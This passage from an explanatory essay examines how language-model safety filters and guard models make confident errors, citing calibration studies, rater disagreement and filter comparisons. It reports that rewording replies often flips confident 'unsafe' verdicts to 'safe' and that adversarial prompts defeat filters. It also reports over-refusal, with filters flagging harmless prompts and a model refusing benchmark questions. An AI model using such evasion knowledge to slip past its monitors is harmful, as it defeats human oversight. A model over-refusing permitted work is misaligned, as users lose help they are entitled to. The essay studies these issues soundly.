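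Defenders of safety cases reply that these are failures of execution and oversight. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended that they be shorter, written by people who know the equipment, and focused on its main risks. An explicit argument also lets outsiders criticize it. Anyone can read SMIRK's case and see that it leaves out darkness, traffic and bicycles, whereas Uber had no corporate safety plan for a reviewer to check for similar gaps.

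The reply is convincing only if evidence can overturn the argument. In a useful case for a pedestrian classifier, the developer would, for example, predict at most one confident miss per 100,000 pedestrians and commit to turning off self-driving if road data show a higher rate. If the developer would keep the cars driving themselves whatever the data showed, the case only describes the system.

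## Do the safety filters of language models fail in the same way?

Developers of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use classifiers to stop dangerous conversations, for example about weapons or self-harm. These filters make confident errors for some of the same reasons as the classifiers in cars. The text also often leaves out who is asking and why, and better features cannot supply that information.

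### From a message to a verdict

A filter can check the user's message (the prompt), the language model's reply, or both. Many filters are themselves language models, called guard models, which developers train to answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how to get a confidence score from a guard model. The model computes a logit for every word it could write next. Applying softmax to the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" alone gives the two probabilities. If the logit is 1 for "safe" and 3 for "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" is 88%.

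Other software then acts on the verdict, for example by blocking the reply or switching to a less capable model. Some developers filter in two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a first check that takes little compute and reuses numbers the language model has already produced while processing the conversation. If this check flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier examines it.

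### When the text leaves out the answer

Suppose someone asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. A nurse might ask this to check a prescription, a novelist to plot a murder, and a person at risk to plan self-harm. If all three type the same words, the filter receives identical inputs, and no network can tell the three people apart. The filter never receives evidence of who is asking or why, whereas the software in Tempe discarded evidence that its sensors had recorded.

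If 1% of the people who send this question are at risk, a perfectly calibrated filter gives each sender a 1% probability of being at risk. The developer then has to choose one response for everyone. Explaining the danger and where to find help may serve the whole group better than refusing, much as slowing gently is a suitable response to an unclear object on the road.

More detail does not always reveal the purpose of a request. In biology, legitimate work on vaccines and treatments often uses the same methods as work on harmful pathogens, as Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*.

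Earlier messages can help clarify an ambiguous request. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. A filter that checks each message alone misses this evidence. The language model could also reply with a question about the user's reasons, but the answer may be untrue.

### People disagree about what is unsafe

Even people who read the whole conversation often disagree about whether it is safe. *DICES Dataset* (2023) compared experts' labels for 350 chatbot conversations with the majority vote of a large, diverse group of raters. The experts and the majority disagreed on 34% of the conversations, with 30% judged unsafe only by the experts and 4% only by the majority. By the experts' standard, a filter that reproduced the majority vote perfectly would wrongly pass those 30%.

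Experts also disagree with each other. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Experts who rated the replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time (The Star, *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations*, 2025).

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) treats disagreement among raters as information instead of noise. It cites research in which LGBTQ+ raters were more likely than other raters to call posts toxic. Labelling posts by majority vote can erase the judgement of the people a post targets, and it trains the filter to be more certain than the raters were.

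One response is to add a label for disputed cases. The guard model in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) can label a text "controversial", which its strict mode treats as unsafe and its loose mode as safe. For the smallest version of the model, switching from strict to loose raised the F1 score (higher is better) from 64.8 to 73.4 on one Chinese collection and lowered it from 84.3 to 73.0 on another. The published averages use the better mode for each collection, so they overstate how well the model would work for a developer, who has to choose a mode before knowing which one will work better.

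Most calibration tests treat a single stored label as the truth, so some of the "errors" they count are probably cases on which reasonable people would disagree.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public collections. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for replies, at 11.4%. Several models gave most of their predictions a confidence between 90% and 100%. ECE also varied widely between collections: WildGuard's was 4.4% on one collection of prompts and 33.8% on another.

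Temperature scaling helped only a little. The researchers fitted each model's temperature on one small collection and applied it to the others, because a developer may have no labelled examples of the conversations a filter will process. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, but MD-Judge's on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

More recent results are better but uneven. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guard models, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. The table shows seven. The average loss is cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors most heavily. The last column covers harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

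| Guard model | ECE | Average loss | F1 score | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.33 | 84.9 | 12.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.47 | 78.1 | 5.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.48 | 84.8 | 23.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 1.69 | 75.8 | 6.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 | 82.8 | 19.8% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1% | 0.51 | 35.7 | 2.0% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 0.63 | 70.1 | 72.1% |

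ECE alone can miss extremely confident errors. Llama Guard 4's ECE is in the middle of the range, but its average loss of 1.69 is more than twice that of any other model tested. A single prediction with that loss gives the correct label a probability of only 18%. Since the model is usually right, some of its errors must have had extremely high confidence.

Unlike the others, LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and estimates how likely those words would be if the text were safe and if it were unsafe. If they are four times as likely in an unsafe text, it assigns an 80% probability that the text is unsafe. This figure assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only one text in 1,000 were unsafe, the probability should be about 0.4%.

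Lek and colleagues also counted the wrong labels that each filter gave with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard made far fewer of these errors than Qwen3Guard, though the researchers were testing their own model. This count is the most relevant measure for a filter that acts on high scores. LLaDA-Guard's lead over WildGuard in F1 score is too small to matter.

Letting a guard model reason before it answers can make its confidence less useful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared two guards for text and images. The label-only guard had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. If more than 1% of harmless requests get the top score, no threshold can flag the dangerous requests with that score while keeping false alarms to 1%. Under that 1% limit, the reasoning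 guard caught only about a tenth of the harmful cases it had caught without it.

### Shortcuts in text

Some guard models rely on suspicious phrases, just as the X-ray network relied on chest drains. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts a tenth at a time and recalculated the probability of danger after each step. It often jumped from low to nearly certain when a single fragment appeared, whereas ideally it would rise gradually as the evidence accumulated. In one example the fragment was "credit card details", and moving it within the prompt could reverse the classification.

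They also tested whether the prompt affects filters that are supposed to judge the reply. They paired each of 250 harmless replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard, but by only 6 for LLaDA-Guard. ShieldGemma, which uses separate instructions for prompts and replies, showed no increase. Liu and colleagues had found the same fault with blank replies. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank reply an average 63% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones.

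Wording can also affect safety scores. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a guard model scored the polite refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 for safety, but scored another, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", at only 0.41. The word "unsafe" may explain the difference. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, replacing a blank prompt with that one word cut the original Llama Guard's probability of "safe" from 76% to 18%.

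Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models on automatically reworded replies. Among replies that a model had labelled unsafe with at least 75% confidence, between 36% and 75% had at least one rewording that the model labelled safe. Fewer than 1% of replies confidently labelled safe flipped to unsafe. The first result is less certain than it looks, because the same small language model wrote the rewordings and checked that they kept their meaning, and because round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few replies were confidently labelled unsafe.

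Training a guard model to score all versions of a reply alike reduced its expected calibration error by up to 40%. But on unfamiliar styles such as legal language and pirate talk, the share of Granite Guardian's confidently safe verdicts that flipped rose from 19% to 27%.

*UniGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to confidence. During training, it averages the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct label across other versions of the same case, then pulls the model's confidence towards that average. If two other versions get 0.9 and 0.5, the target is 0.7. This discourages confidence that depends on how a case is presented, but it cannot distinguish the nurse from the person at risk, because every version of the question lacks the same fact.

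### How often do filters block harmless requests?

Lek and colleagues' comparison includes harmless prompts, such as how to kill a mosquito, and the guard models in the table flagged between 2% and 72% of them. ShieldGemma flagged the fewest, but its low F1 score on the other collections shows that it was a poor filter overall.

Researchers also measure how often the language model itself refuses. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) measures the share of the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest collection that the model refuses. WildGuard classifies each reply as a refusal or not, so its mistakes affect the result.

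Rates on real traffic are much lower, since most conversations are far from the boundary. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's own paper, reports that the company's earlier filter refused 0.38% of real traffic and the newer one refuses 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. Some of those refusals may be justified. Some groups could also be refused far more often than the average. If all the refusals fell on a profession that sends one request in 1,000, half of its requests would be refused.

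Anthropic deliberately set the safety filters for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, to trigger on some requests that it knew were likely harmless, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. This "safety margin" was much larger than at any earlier launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, in an outside test, the model refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic benchmark.

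Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's own testing, an August update reduced how often biology-related requests were switched to a less capable model by about 85%. Users should see far fewer switches on everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results. The percentage doesn't show how many harmless requests the filter still catches, or whether dangerous requests now get through more often. In its help pages, Anthropic still advises against using Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research.

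A wide margin is easier to justify for a filter than for a car, because an unnecessary switch usually only weakens the answer. But if the user is in distress, a blunt refusal could end a conversation that might have led to help.

### Why ordinary traffic understates the risk

Some people search for requests that a filter will misjudge, whereas pedestrians don't study a car's classifier to find its mistakes. Because these people don't choose requests at random, an error rate of one in 100,000 on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how often they will succeed, and the 3 ÷ *n* rule for error-free tests fails. On a collection of prompts written to defeat safeguards, WildGuard had a high F1 score of 92.8, but its ECE was 34.9%, according to Liu and colleagues.

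Developers of driving systems can often check a decision against later camera images, but developers of filters seldom learn the right answer, because a conversation can end without revealing what the user intended or did. Serious cases are also rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% to 0.15% of its weekly users have sensitive mental health conversations, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, so even a good detector would mostly flag people who are not at risk.

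OpenAI therefore also tests its models on prompts chosen for their high risk. These can measure performance on dangers the developers have thought of, but a test made of short exchanges would miss failures that appear only after many messages. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive situations and listed long conversations among the areas it needed to improve.
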